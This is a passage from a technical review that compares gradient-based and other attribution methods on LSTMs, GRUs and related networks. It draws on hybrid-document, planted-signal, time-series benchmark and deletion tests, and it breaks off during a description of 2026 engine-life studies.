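The arithmetic task determines which numbers matter, but in real text the important words aren't known for certain. For *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018) therefore created texts in which the important words should at least be in a known place.

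Sentences from different documents were shuffled and joined in groups of ten, and a network then classified each hybrid document. If it predicted "electronics", for example, an attribution method scored a hit when the word it scored highest was in a sentence from a post about electronics. Hybrid documents with no sentences from the predicted class were dropped.

One set of documents came from 20 Newsgroups, a collection of online posts on 20 topics, and the other from positive and negative Yelp reviews. The networks included an LSTM and a gated recurrent unit (GRU), which has gates but no separate cell state. Both read each text in both directions. For comparison, Poerner and colleagues trained a convolutional network, which isn't recurrent and detects short phrases. On ordinary documents, all three correctly classified about 96 per cent of Yelp reviews and 71 to 73 per cent of newsgroup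 posts.

The table shows the share of hits. The last two columns are for the verb test described below. DeepLIFT resembles LRP, but it distributes the difference between the network's output and its output on a baseline input.

| Method | Newsgroups: GRU | LSTM | Convolutional | Yelp: GRU | LSTM | Convolutional | Subject: GRU | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.63 |
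| Input-times-gradient | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| IG, 50 steps | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.82 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Random word | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.27 | 0.27 |

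On newsgroups, saliency found the right part of the document 79 per cent of the time for the convolutional network but only 25 per cent for the LSTM, hardly better than picking a word at random. Multiplying the gradient by the input raised the LSTM's score to 59 per cent, still well below the 79 per cent of LRP. The gap was much smaller on Yelp, where a random word is usually in the right part of the document.

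The test assumes that the most important word comes from a document of the predicted class. Poerner and colleagues did not check this for individual texts and admit that it isn't always true, since a positive review can contain negative sentences. But these exceptions can't explain the LSTM's low score for saliency. Their own method, LIMSSE, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on many short extracts, scored 0.83 for the LSTM and 0.89 for the convolutional network. An attribution method could therefore find the expected answer in most documents for both networks.

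The cause is less certain. Poerner and colleagues suspected that large stored values had saturated the tanh applied to the LSTM's cell state. A GRU's hidden values always stay between −1 and 1, where tanh is closer to linear, which may be why input-times-gradient worked much better for the GRU. The researchers expected IG to handle saturation and were surprised that it scored only 0.60. Perhaps 50 steps were too few, as in Hao's networks. The completeness check could have shown whether the 50-step sum was accurate.

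A loss of gradient over time could also have contributed. Because these networks read in both directions, the heatmaps would then favour words near the beginning and end of a document, which are often in the wrong sentence. The hit rates don't show where the highlighted words were, so they can't be used to distinguish this explanation from saturation.

Cell decomposition, another method in the comparison, measures how much of the cell's content at each word survives the later forget gates, ignoring influence that passes through the gates themselves. For the LSTMs, it scored 0.77 on newsgroups, 0.92 on Yelp and 0.86 on the verb test. These scores suggest that the trained LSTMs kept much of their information in the cell, as Hao's counters do, instead of rewriting it at every step, as Hao's finite-state network does.

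Poerner and colleagues also used 188 newsgroup posts in which a person had marked the relevant words. For the posts that the LSTM classified correctly, the top-scoring word was one of the marked words in 14 per cent of posts with input-times-gradient, 21 per cent with IG and 74 per cent with LRP. On the convolutional network, all three methods scored about 80 per cent. Human labels can't establish what the network used, but LRP computes its scores from the network, so it would be unlikely to pick out the marked words so often if the LSTM did not rely on them.

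### Finding the subject of a verb

In "the children with the telescope are home", the plural "are" agrees with "children", not the nearer "telescope". Poerner and colleagues trained networks to read Wikipedia sentences up to the verb and predict whether it would be singular or plural. Both the GRU and the LSTM were right about 99 per cent of the time. For each correct prediction, an attribution method was credited with a hit if it gave the subject the highest score.

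Many subjects are right next to their verbs, so always choosing the last word before the verb would have scored 0.66, which is higher than saliency scored for the LSTM. Also for the LSTM, input-times-gradient scored 0.73, IG 0.78 and LRP 0.86. For the GRU, IG and LRP both scored 0.90.

High accuracy alone doesn't show that the network relied on the subject, because other words can reveal the verb's number. In "few if any events in history are", the word "few" already points to a plural verb. Poerner and colleagues mention this example but did not change the subjects to see whether the predictions would change. Occlusion offers a partial check, since removing the subject lowered the LSTM's score for the predicted number more than removing any other word did in 86 per cent of the sentences. Some of input-times-gradient's failures to pick out the subject are therefore probably errors of the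 method.

They also looked at sentences in which the network predicted the wrong number for the verb. If it wrongly predicted a plural verb, something plural in the sentence probably caused the error. They therefore counted a hit when the word ranked most relevant was any noun with the predicted number, rather than the correct one. Input-times-gradient and IG both scored 0.46 for the LSTM, compared with 0.52 for LRP, 0.19 for saliency and 0.12 for a random word. None of these methods reliably explained the errors, although the test may have missed some correct explanations because a misleading word need not be a noun.

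Hao (2020), in *Attribution Analysis of Grammatical Dependencies in LSTMs*, applied LRP to the same agreement task with language models, networks trained to predict words in ordinary text. The models that predicted verb forms more accurately were also better at distinguishing subjects from other nouns, as measured by LRP. Scores unrelated to the networks' behaviour would be unlikely to show this pattern. But a correlation across models doesn't confirm that the heatmap for any one sentence is right, and the study uses LRP to measure the models rather than testing LRP itself.

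A score per word also doesn't show how the subject affects the verb. In *Influence Paths for Characterizing Subject-Verb Number Agreement in LSTM Language Models*, Lu, Mardziel and colleagues (2020) divided the subject's influence among paths through individual gates or neurons of an LSTM language model. They also traced the influence of nouns that interfere with agreement. This kind of analysis can show whether the cell stores the subject directly or the subject acts by changing a gate.

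### Planting the important words

Poerner and colleagues had to assume which words mattered, whereas Bastings and colleagues inserted special tokens that determine the label, to make sure that their networks had something specific to rely on. They used three kinds of rule. In the simplest, one token determines the label. In the second, a token determines the label only if another special token is also in the text. In the third, the order of two tokens determines the label. They added texts with these tokens to three collections, making each 20 per cent larger.

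For the two-token rules, they also inserted one of the tokens alone into some of the original texts without changing the label, which encourages a network to check for both tokens. However, the texts they used to confirm that the networks had learned the rule all contained both tokens, so the check could not show whether the networks ignored a lone token.

The next table gives the share of the highest-scoring words that were planted tokens, counting the top word for the first rule and the top two for the others. Each cell lists results for short extracts from film reviews, full film reviews and Wikipedia comments, in that order. LIME masks random words and fits a linear model to the network's outputs.

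| Method (LSTM) | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency, L2 norm | 0.95 / 1.00 / 0.37 | 0.50 / 0.50 / 0.54 | 0.51 / 0.52 / 0.56 |
| Saliency, mean | 0.28 / 0.25 / 0.59 | 0.23 / 0.27 / 0.48 | 0.28 / 0.20 / 0.60 |
| Input-times-gradient | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.76 / 0.35 / 0.68 | 0.92 / 0.81 / 0.88 |
| IG, zero baseline | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.72 / 0.67 / 0.95 | 0.83 / 0.79 / 0.95 |
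| IG, unknown-word baseline | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 0.71 / 0.71 | 0.71 / 0.81 / 0.78 |
| LIME | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.84 / 0.66 / 0.85 | 0.85 / 0.80 / 0.66 |

When only one token was relevant, input-times-gradient made no mistakes, even in full reviews of about 200 words. With two relevant tokens, all the methods made mistakes, and saliency with a norm typically found only one of the pair. For ordered pairs in the short extracts, which average 20 tokens, saliency's lower-ranked token came 15th on average, compared with 17th for a random ranking. Input-times-gradient found 92 per cent of the same tokens, so the network probably used both and saliency missed one.

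Input-times-gradient probably got its worst result, 0.35, because the product of gradient and input was negative, and the ranking put words that count against the prediction at the bottom. In the full reviews with a token in context, it ranked the lower of the two planted tokens 212th on average, while a random ranking would have put it 161st. A vanishing gradient was not the cause, since saliency with a norm ranked the same token 22nd, which means the gradient there was usually large.

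That may be partly because the expectation is wrong. A network could use the extra token as weak evidence for one label, which the combination of tokens then overrides. A negative score would then correctly describe one of the token's effects, even though the prediction depends on the token being present. LIME, which uses no derivatives, also did poorly on these texts, ranking the lower-ranked of the two tokens 82nd on average.

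Increasing the number of integration steps from 100 to 1,000 changed IG's results by at most 0.03, so coarse integration probably doesn't explain its mistakes here. The baseline mattered more. For a token in context, replacing the zero vector with the vector for an unknown word raised the result from 0.72 to 0.88 in the short extracts but lowered it from 0.95 to 0.71 in the Wikipedia comments.

It also mattered whether IG explained the network's raw score $F$ or the probability $p=\sigma(F)$. The two gradients differ only by a factor:

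$$
\nabla p=p(1-p)\,\nabla F .
$$

At a single point, this factor is the same for every word, so it can't change the order of the saliency or input-times-gradient scores. Along the IG path, though, it varies and gives most weight to points where the network is undecided. When a single token was planted in full reviews, 1,000-step IG with a zero baseline found it every time when applied to the raw score, but only 75 per cent of the time when applied to the probability.

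Unlike the LSTMs in the earlier sections, these have an attention layer, which combines the hidden states from all positions into the output. The gradient can therefore reach an early word without passing back through all the later steps. The perfect result on long reviews doesn't show that gradients survive in an LSTM that relies on its final state, which is where the mathematical argument predicts the greatest loss. Each result also comes from a single trained network, so small differences between methods may not be reliable.

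Bastings and colleagues ran the same tests on BERT, a transformer, which has no recurrence. Saliency with a norm found at least 96 per cent of the planted tokens in eight of the nine combinations of rule and dataset. Input-times-gradient found between 29 and 59 per cent. On the LSTMs, input-times-gradient was usually the better of the two, so a gradient method that works well on one kind of network may not work on another.

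## Trained networks on time series with planted signals

An attribution heatmap for a multivariate time series scores every measurement at every moment, and people can't easily judge it by eye. Researchers therefore test attribution methods on artificial noise with a signal planted at known places. Ismail and colleagues did this in 2019 to test their argument that an LSTM's saliency fades with distance from the end of the sequence.

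### A block of signal in noise

Each sample has 100 steps and 100 features of random noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Samples of one class have 1 added to every value in a rectangular block, and samples of the other have 1 subtracted. The block lies in the first 30 steps (early), the next 40 (middle) or the last 30 (late). Saliency is the absolute value of the derivative.

They score each heatmap in two ways. The overlap compares the saliency $R_i$ of each value with the size of the value itself, and higher is better:

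$$
J=\frac{\sum_i \min(|x_i|,R_i)}{\sum_i \max(|x_i|,R_i)} .
$$

The distance compares the heatmap with a reference $r_i$ that is 1 inside the block and 0 outside, and lower is better:

$$
D=\frac{\sum_i |r_i-R_i|}{\sum_i r_i} .
$$

Each cell of the table gives the results for the early, middle and late block, in that order.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Overlap | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain LSTM | 53.4 / 98.6 / 100.0 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.019 | 1.006 / 1.003 / 0.985 |
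| Bidirectional LSTM | 50.7 / 53.2 / 100.0 | 0.000 / 0.000 / 0.013 | 1.004 / 1.003 / 0.990 |
| LSTM, max pooling | 99.9 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.002 / 0.001 / 0.002 | 1.006 / 1.004 / 1.006 |
| LSTM, mean pooling | 99.9 / 100.0 / 99.9 | 0.007 / 0.038 / 0.033 | 1.024 / 0.974 / 0.997 |
| LSTM, self-attention | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.048 / 0.048 / 0.045 | 0.973 / 0.963 / 0.973 |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 100.0 / 100.0 / 100.0 | 0.103 / 0.124 / 0.110 | 0.914 / 0.891 / 0.903 |

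The plain LSTM's heatmap for the early block does not show an attribution failure. The network's accuracy was 53.4 per cent, where guessing gives 50, so it had hardly learned to use the block. A faithful heatmap should therefore leave the block blank. Yet the paper's main illustration of vanishing saliency is a sample with an early block. The plain LSTM was also at chance on three other data sets, one with a block whose position varied and two with three separate blocks. Of the six data sets in the main results, it solved only the two with a middle or a late block.

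The middle block gives better evidence, because the network was right 98.6 per cent of the time there with an overlap of 0.000. The heatmap that Ismail and colleagues print for one such sample is bright only in the last few steps, which contain only noise.

### What the overlap measures

The best overlap in the table is only 0.124, which suggests a problem with the measure. (The supplement also lists an overlap of 100.0, which must be a misprint.) If every derivative is smaller than the value it belongs to, the formula reduces to

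$$
J=\frac{\sum_i R_i}{\sum_i |x_i|},
$$

which depends on how large the derivatives are and not at all on where they are. Ismail and colleagues mention no rescaling of the heatmaps before this comparison.

Suppose the block fills 15 per cent of the sample. A heatmap with 1 everywhere inside the block and 0 everywhere outside would have an overlap of about 0.13, because the noise outside still counts in the denominator. Dividing that heatmap by 100 leaves the picture identical once the colours are rescaled, but reduces the overlap to 0.002. A heatmap that copied the size of every value, including the noise, would score a perfect 1. (These figures were calculated for this report.) An overlap near zero may therefore mean only that the derivatives are small.

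One reviewer questioned both measures in the reviews that the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019) published with the paper. The reviewer called the reference value of 1 arbitrary and saw no reason to penalise a derivative for exceeding it. The published reply included a promise that the distance would never exceed 1, but the final tables contain values up to 1.024.

A blank heatmap has a distance of exactly 1. If no derivative inside the block exceeds 1, a distance above 1 means that the heatmap's total is larger outside the block than inside, whatever its scale. By this test, the plain LSTM's heatmaps fell mostly outside the middle block and mostly inside the late one, as expected if gradients fade. The test is weak, because even the middle block covers at most 40 per cent of a sample, so an evenly spread heatmap would also have a distance above 1.

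The LSTMs with max pooling solved all three tasks, with 99.9 per cent accuracy on the early block, but their overlap never exceeded 0.002. Max pooling takes each hidden unit's largest value across all steps, so the gradient can reach the step where that value occurred without passing through the later ones. Overlap was as low for the late block as for the early one, so distance from the end of the sequence can't explain the low scores, although small derivatives could.

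The expected heatmap may also be too strict a standard, because a network can solve the task without using the whole block. If it adds up $k$ of the planted values, its error rate is $\Phi(-\sqrt{k})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Five values are enough for 98.7 per cent accuracy and ten for 99.9 per cent. An LSTM could find that many in a single time step and ignore the rest, in which case a faithful heatmap would leave most of the block blank. It would still not give high scores to noise at the end of the series.

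### Brain scans with a rest period

Ismail and colleagues found a more convincing control in real data, where they knew one stretch carried no information. The recordings come from the Human Connectome Project, which scanned people's brains during various tasks, and show the activity of 360 brain regions over time. The networks had to tell a gambling task from a memory task, using 566 people for training and 183 for testing. Each sample had 38 steps recorded during the task, followed by 10 steps of rest.

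Networks trained on the rest periods alone did no better than chance. But when an LSTM was given both parts, more than 70 per cent of the features in the top-scoring tenth came from the rest period, which makes up only 21 per cent of the steps.

Removing this top tenth lowered the LSTM's accuracy by 2 percentage points. Ismail and colleagues compare this with a drop of 9.5 points when they removed the top tenth from an LSTM with input-cell attention, their proposed remedy. But the second network may depend more heavily on a few features. They also removed the second network's highest-scoring features from the plain LSTM's input, and its accuracy fell by 6 points. This comparison is fairer because the network stays the same, and it shows that the plain LSTM relied on features ranked below the noise in its own heatmap.

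The paper reports the drops in accuracy but not the starting values, and it doesn't explain what replaced the removed features. Rest data might also help in combination with task data, even though performance on the rest period alone was at chance. A large effect is unlikely because removing mostly rest data reduced accuracy only slightly.

### Seventy data sets and four kinds of network

In a later and larger study, *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions*, Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) combined ten designs with seven ways of generating the background to make 70 artificial data sets, each with 50 time steps and 50 features. In some designs, the block of signal moves from sample to sample. In others, the signal is confined to a few steps or a few features, or its position alone determines the class.

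The benchmark covers plain LSTMs, LSTMs with input-cell attention, transformers and temporal convolutional networks (TCNs), which apply learned filters along the time axis. Its attribution methods include gradients, IG and DeepLIFT, and also occlusion and other methods that need no derivatives. The reported results come only from networks with more than 95 per cent accuracy, which removes the main ambiguity of the earlier experiments.

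The scores also improved. Weighted precision is the share of the high-scoring features' total saliency that falls on planted features. Weighted recall is the share of the planted features' total saliency that falls on those that scored high. Both are ratios of saliencies, so multiplying a heatmap by a constant doesn't change them.

Ismail and colleagues also masked the highest-scoring features and measured the loss of accuracy. They replaced each masked value with fresh noise from the known background distribution, so that the inputs stayed similar to the training data. For the LSTM, masking the features scored highest by any method had almost the same effect as masking features at random. This was true even of methods that use no derivatives, so vanishing gradients do not fully explain the failure.

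Redundancy may be part of the explanation. In the larger designs, more than 35 per cent of the 2,500 values carry the signal, and with Gaussian noise about ten such values are enough for 99.9 per cent accuracy. Removing a single value then changes the output very little, so occlusion gives it a small score even if the network uses it. Random masking also removes many planted values, which makes it a harder baseline to beat.

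### The right moment but the wrong feature

Across architectures, the methods often identified the informative time steps but gave high scores to nearly all features in them. Ismail and colleagues suggest that the methods fail to separate the time and feature dimensions, but they do not identify the mathematical mechanism. The heatmaps for the same data were much clearer when they treated each series as an image and used an ordinary convolutional network.

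For a recurrent network, the chain rule suggests one possible mechanism:

$$
\frac{\partial F}{\partial x_{t,i}}=\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}\,\frac{\partial s_t}{\partial x_{t,i}} .
$$

All features of a time step share the first factor, so it can brighten or darken the whole step in the heatmap. Only the second factor differs between features, and it isn't necessarily small for features that contain only noise. If different features carry the signal in different samples, the network has to remain sensitive to all of them.

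A heatmap that highlights noise may then be accurate. If a network adds up all 50 features of a step, 10 of which contain the signal, the derivative is the same for all 50. Multiplying by the input doesn't cleanly separate signal from noise, since a noise value with mean 0 exceeds a planted value with mean 1 about 24 per cent of the time (own calculation). In those cases the noise contributed more to the output than the signal did, but a heatmap that showed this would get a lower precision score on the benchmark.

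One reviewer, in the reports published by NeurIPS (2020), objected that most of the data sets were really images with one axis renamed as time, so the result might reflect how the data were made. In their published reply, Ismail and colleagues reported the same pattern on a new data set, in which the signal came from a time-series process and the class depended on the signal's sum over several steps. Another objection was that LSTMs were already known to have vanishing gradients. They replied that the other three architectures don't have this problem and that the methods still missed the right features. This reply strengthens the general finding but makes it less specific to recurrent networks.

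### Input-cell attention

The first of three remedies from this group gives the gradient a shorter path. In an LSTM with input-cell attention, each step receives weighted averages of all the inputs so far instead of the current input alone. If $X_t$ is the matrix of the first $t$ inputs, with one row per step, the network computes

$$
A_t=\mathrm{softmax}\bigl(W_2\tanh(W_1X_t^{\top})\bigr),\qquad M_t=A_tX_t ,
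$$

and feeds $M_t$ to the LSTM. Each row of $A_t$ contains weights that add up to 1, and there are $r$ such rows. The last step therefore has direct access to the first input, and so does the gradient.

The network also has direct access to the planted signal. If the early block covers 30 of 100 steps, a plain average over all steps leaves 0.3 of the signal in each planted feature and reduces the noise to a standard deviation of 0.1. Using just one of these averaged features, 99.9 per cent of samples could be classified correctly without any memory (own calculation). One of the 2019 reviewers similarly argued that the LSTM's own gradients still vanish and that attention merely bypasses them.

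In reply, Ismail and colleagues applied attention to the last ten steps only. Saliency for a middle block lasted longer than in a plain LSTM but still faded. They took this as evidence that attention at the last steps doesn't account for the whole improvement. The reviewer was not persuaded, because the sudden change in input type could itself have disturbed the LSTM.

The amount of computation grows with the square of the sequence length, because every step uses all earlier ones. The LSTM also needs $r$ times as many input weights unless the rows of $M_t$ are averaged, as they were in the experiments. More importantly, the result is a different network. Accuracy on the early block rose from 53.4 to 100 per cent, so the new heatmap can't describe how the old network behaved. In the brain-scan experiment, the modified network's heatmap did help to find features that the plain LSTM used, but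 only the removal test on the plain LSTM could establish that it used them.

### Saliency-guided training

The second remedy leaves the architecture alone and changes the training. Ismail, Feizi and Corrada Bravo (2021), in *Improving Deep Learning Interpretability by Saliency Guided Training*, mask the features with the lowest gradients during training and replace them with random values from the same range. Besides the usual classification loss $\mathcal L$, the network minimises the difference between its outputs for the original input $X$ and the masked input $\tilde X$:

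$$
\mathcal L\bigl(f(X),y\bigr)+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\bigl(f(X)\,\|\,f(\tilde X)\bigr).
$$

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. It encourages the network to ignore features with low gradients, so that a low gradient indicates, as readers of the heatmap assume, that a feature has little effect on the output.

Training needs twice the memory. On an image task, each pass through the data took 75 seconds instead of 24, and total training time roughly tripled. Someone also has to choose how many features to mask.

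The next table gives average results on the ten designs of the 2020 benchmark, as differences from a random heatmap. Each cell shows the value after ordinary training, then after guided training.

| Network | Precision, gradient | Precision, IG | Recall, gradient | Recall, IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | −0.113, −0.119 | −0.083, −0.024 | −0.017, 0.019 | 0.062, 0.121 |
| LSTM, input-cell attention | 0.060, 0.118 | 0.188, 0.245 | 0.075, 0.136 | 0.185, 0.198 |
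| TCN | 0.106, 0.168 | 0.233, 0.291 | 0.125, 0.171 | 0.191, 0.210 |
| Transformer | −0.054, −0.062 | 0.061, 0.044 | 0.102, 0.104 | 0.182, 0.176 |

For the plain LSTM, precision stayed below random after guided training with all six methods in the comparison. IG came closest to random. In a separate test with early, middle and late blocks, Ismail and colleagues conclude that guided training removed the LSTM's bias towards late steps. Both results can be true, since a heatmap may be equally imprecise at every position. But they don't report the networks' accuracies on this test, and in 2019 the plain LSTM had failed to learn the early block. If guided training helped it learn the task, the heatmap could have improved for that reason alone.

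The method also uses the gradient to choose which features to mask. If a network stores an early input in a saturated unit, that input has a low gradient and training will mask it. The outputs for the masked and unmasked inputs then differ, so training has to change the network, either by raising that gradient or by making the network depend less on the early input. The loss doesn't favour either change. In both cases, the heatmap explains the new network rather than the one that stored the input in a saturated unit.

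### Temporal saliency rescaling

The third remedy, proposed with the 2020 benchmark, can explain an existing network without retraining it. Temporal saliency rescaling starts from any heatmap method $R$. It sets all features at step $t$ to zero, computes a new heatmap, and adds up how much all the scores have changed:

$$
\Delta_t=\sum_{k,i}\bigl|R_{k,i}(X)-R_{k,i}(\bar X_t)\bigr| ,
$$

where $\bar X_t$ is the input with step $t$ masked. For steps where this change exceeds a threshold, it then masks one feature at a time and measures the change in the same way. The final score is the product of the step's change and the feature's change.

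Without a threshold, a series with 50 steps and 50 features needs 2,550 masked heatmaps. If the threshold keeps only a tenth of the steps, the number falls to 300. Scoring steps and features separately takes 100, but this version masks each feature over the whole series, so it can't show whether the feature mattered more at one moment than another. In a review published by NeurIPS, a reviewer also complained that the paper gave no guidance on choosing the threshold.

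The published scores cover only some of the networks. In the paper, rescaling raised the area under the precision–recall curve for a TCN's gradient heatmap from 0.331 to 0.399 for a middle block and from 0.225 to 0.335 for a moving one. The reply to reviewers adds the following values for the same measure. Masking here means scoring each feature by how much the loss changes when that feature is removed.

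| Method | Middle block: LSTM with input-cell attention | TCN | Transformer | Few steps: LSTM with input-cell attention | TCN | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.494 | 0.237 | 0.288 | 0.218 | 0.334 | 0.027 |
| Masking | 0.332 | 0.348 | 0.382 | 0.180 | 0.000 | 0.028 |
| Rescaled gradient | 0.677 | 0.541 | 0.437 | 0.378 | 0.103 | 0.307 |

Rescaling helped in five of the six cases and made the TCN's heatmap much worse in the sixth. Neither set of results includes a plain LSTM. In the reply, Ismail and colleagues call the method an early attempt and expect a better solution once researchers understand the cause.

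Rescaling finds the right input in the one-unit network that remembers the sign of its first input, where the plain gradient missed it. When the first input is 1 and the next ten are 0, masking the first input returns the state to zero, where gradients are huge, and the heatmap changes by about 2,047 in total. Masking any other input leaves the heatmap unchanged. Rescaling works here because it removes the input completely, while the gradient measures only the effect of a small change.

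Masking works here only when there is a single early input to remove. Suppose the first two inputs are both 1 and the last is 0.2. Masking either early input leaves the other to set the memory, so the heatmap changes by less than 0.00001. Masking the last input, which has no effect on the sign, changes it by about 0.03 (own calculations). The heatmap is again biased towards the end, and a planted block with dozens of informative steps has far more redundancy than two inputs.

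Researchers have nevertheless used the idea. Islam and Fox (2024), in *WinTSR*, adapted it to forecasting by measuring the importance of past steps within a window. *An Explainable Neural Radiomic Sequence Model with Spatiotemporal Continuity* (2025) combines the idea with IG to find the key features and moments in a series of lung scans.

### Challenges from 2025 and 2026

Jang and colleagues come closest to a rebuttal, arguing that the usual tests underrate IG because they remove all the top-scoring points at once. If some points support the prediction and others oppose it, their effects cancel, and a good heatmap looks useless. When the researchers predicted patient deaths from hospital records, removing the 10 per cent of points with the largest absolute IG scores left 97.4 per cent of predictions unchanged. Using the same scores but removing the most positive points instead left 85.5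 per cent unchanged.

They propose removing points one at a time and adding up every change in the prediction. By this measure, IG scored 0.342 and three recent methods scored between 0.013 and 0.204. They acknowledge that alternating between supporting and opposing points can inflate the score. Cancellation might also have affected the 2020 masking results for LSTMs, but not the precision and recall scores, which compare heatmaps with the planted signal and don't involve predictions.

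Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They planted patterns such as pulses and waves in series of 150 steps and trained convolutional networks on them. Nearly all the networks scored above 0.9 in accuracy. Removal tests and comparisons with the planted positions often gave different results for which class had the better heatmaps. In the 2020 benchmark, the methods with the steepest loss of accuracy usually had the lowest precision and recall.

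In seven of Baer and colleagues' eight data sets, heatmaps found the planted pattern better in the class where it was stronger or longer. They conclude that attribution quality really differs between classes. But a network that has to distinguish a strong pulse from a weak one can recognise the weak class by the absence of a strong pulse. The network would then depend little on the weak pulse, so a faithful heatmap need not highlight it.

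*TimeSliver* (2026) found IG and DeepLIFT to be the strongest existing methods on brain-wave recordings, while *TempShap* (2026) still cites the 2020 benchmark for the claim that saliency doesn't reliably identify important features over time. There seems to be no published replication of the results for plain LSTMs. A useful replication would train LSTMs until they solve the early-block task, remove planted values to find which ones each network needs, and compare the heatmaps with those values using a score that doesn't depend on gradient size.

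## Deletion and conservation tests on models trained on real data

Real data contain no planted signal, so researchers rely on indirect tests, such as deletion and conservation tests. Conservation tests check whether the scores add up to the output, much as the completeness check does for IG. Gradient-based heatmaps of recurrent networks have done badly in some of these tests and well in others.

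### Deleting words from film reviews

Arras and colleagues ran a deletion test on a bidirectional LSTM that sorts sentences from film reviews into five classes, from very negative to very positive. The network classifies 46.3 per cent of sentences correctly, or 82.9 per cent when the only classes are positive and negative. They took the 1,849 test sentences with at least ten words, scored every word for its contribution to the true class, and removed up to three words from each sentence. In correctly classified sentences they removed the highest-scoring words first, which should lower the accuracy. In misclassified sentences they removed the lowest-scoring words first, since these should be the words that caused the error.

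The table gives the change in accuracy on a scale where random deletion is 0 and deletion guided by occlusion is 100.

| Method | Correct sentences, highest scores first | Misclassified sentences, lowest scores first |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency, squared | 35 | −18 |
| Input-times-gradient | 66 | 31 |
| Contextual decomposition | 92 | 36 |
| LRP, all to the signal | 97 | 49 |
| LRP, half to the gate | −3 | 3 |
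| Occlusion, raw score | 96 | 50 |
| Occlusion, probability | 100 | 100 |

Saliency did worse than chance on the misclassified sentences because squaring the gradient removes its sign, so the words with the lowest scores are ones that hardly matter, such as "the". Input-times-gradient keeps the sign and did better, but still much worse than LRP.

Occlusion has a built-in advantage because computing its scores is almost the same operation as the test. Its first deletion is the word whose removal hurts most, so no other method could beat it on that deletion. The advantage is weaker for the second and third words because the scores come from the complete sentence. LRP's result of 97 is more impressive because LRP never removes any words to compute its scores.

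### Three ways a deletion test can mislead

Shortened sentences may be unlike the training data, a weakness that Hao's test avoided. Arras and colleagues got similar results when they replaced the words with zero vectors instead of closing the gaps, which is mildly reassuring. The replacement matters more in other studies. *MambaLIFT* (Kakati and Puhan, 2026) tested attribution methods on VMamba, an image classifier that reads the patches of an image as a sequence. When deleted pixels were replaced with the average colour, the paper's own method beat the best existing one by 4.16 to 3.88 on the smaller of two networks. With blurred pixels instead, the advantage was at most about 0.12.

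Redundant inputs can mask one another's effects in text, as they do in the planted blocks. If any one of four damning words is enough for a negative label, removing three of them does not change the label.

Contributions of opposite sign can also cancel, as Jang and colleagues object. Their main classifier is a single-layer GRU that predicts deaths from hospital records. Their alternative measure, which removes the top $K$ points one at a time, is

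$$
\mathrm{CPD}(x)=\sum_{k=0}^{K-1}\bigl\|F(x_k)-F(x_{k+1})\bigr\|_1 .
$$

Here $x_k$ is the series without the $k$ points that have the largest absolute scores, and $F$ is the vector of class probabilities. The name stands for cumulative prediction difference. A second measure removes the points with the smallest absolute scores instead, which should change the probabilities little if the heatmap is good.

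The objection's arithmetic is correct, because by the triangle inequality this sum is never smaller than the change from removing all $K$ points together. Any difference between the two is change that cancels in the usual test. The choice of test can reverse a ranking of methods. Extrmask and ContraLSP, in the table below, are recent methods based on masking.

| Method | One at a time, 50 points | Top 20% together: drop in probability (percentage points) |
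|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.342 | 0.1 |
| Extrmask | 0.204 | 23.4 |
| ContraLSP | 0.013 | 12.7 |

According to Jang and colleagues, the reversal occurs because the masking methods tend to give no importance to points that oppose the prediction. The removed points then all push the prediction the same way, so their effects add up. With IG, the top fifth of points includes both supporting and opposing ones.

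Alternating between supporting and opposing inputs can inflate the new measure considerably. Suppose ten inputs determine a raw score, five adding 2 and five subtracting 2, so that the predicted probability is 0.5. A perfect heatmap gives all ten the same absolute score, so its result depends on how the software breaks ties. If the software happens to remove supporting and opposing inputs alternately, each removal moves the probability by 0.38 and the total is 3.8. If it removes all the supporting inputs first, the probability soon reaches almost zero, where further removals barely change it, and the total is only 1.0 (own calculations).

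On six real data sets, with zeros as replacements, IG scored higher on this measure than every gradient-free method in the comparison. Its lead was large on hospital records (0.549 against 0.305 for Extrmask) and on boiler-monitoring data (0.752 against 0.496 for ContraLSP). On artificial data with known relevant points, ContraLSP did better, with a precision of 0.970 and a recall of 0.851, against 0.918 and 0.433 for IG. IG's highest scores were mostly on planted points, but it missed many others. The network may not use the points IG missed, though, and neither measure can show whether it does.

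TIMING, the method they propose, changes the path that IG follows. It keeps random stretches of the series at their real values while scaling down the rest, and averages the gradients over many such choices. This makes the intermediate series look more like real data. TIMING scored 0.597 on hospital records, slightly more than IG, and 1.578 on the boiler data, about twice as much. However, its scores no longer satisfy completeness, so users can't check the integration by adding them up.

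### Engines and patients

Two studies from 2026 ran deletion tests on recurrent networks in applied settings, and both recommend IG. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Do RUL explanations hold up?*, trained two-layer LSTMs to predict how many cycles of operation a simulated jet engine had left, using sensor readings from the last 30 cycles. The typical error on the simplest data set was 15.5 cycles. For IG they used 24 integration steps and a baseline of zeros, which represents average readings because they had standardised the data. Their version of occlusion replaced three consecutive readings of one sensor with zeros.

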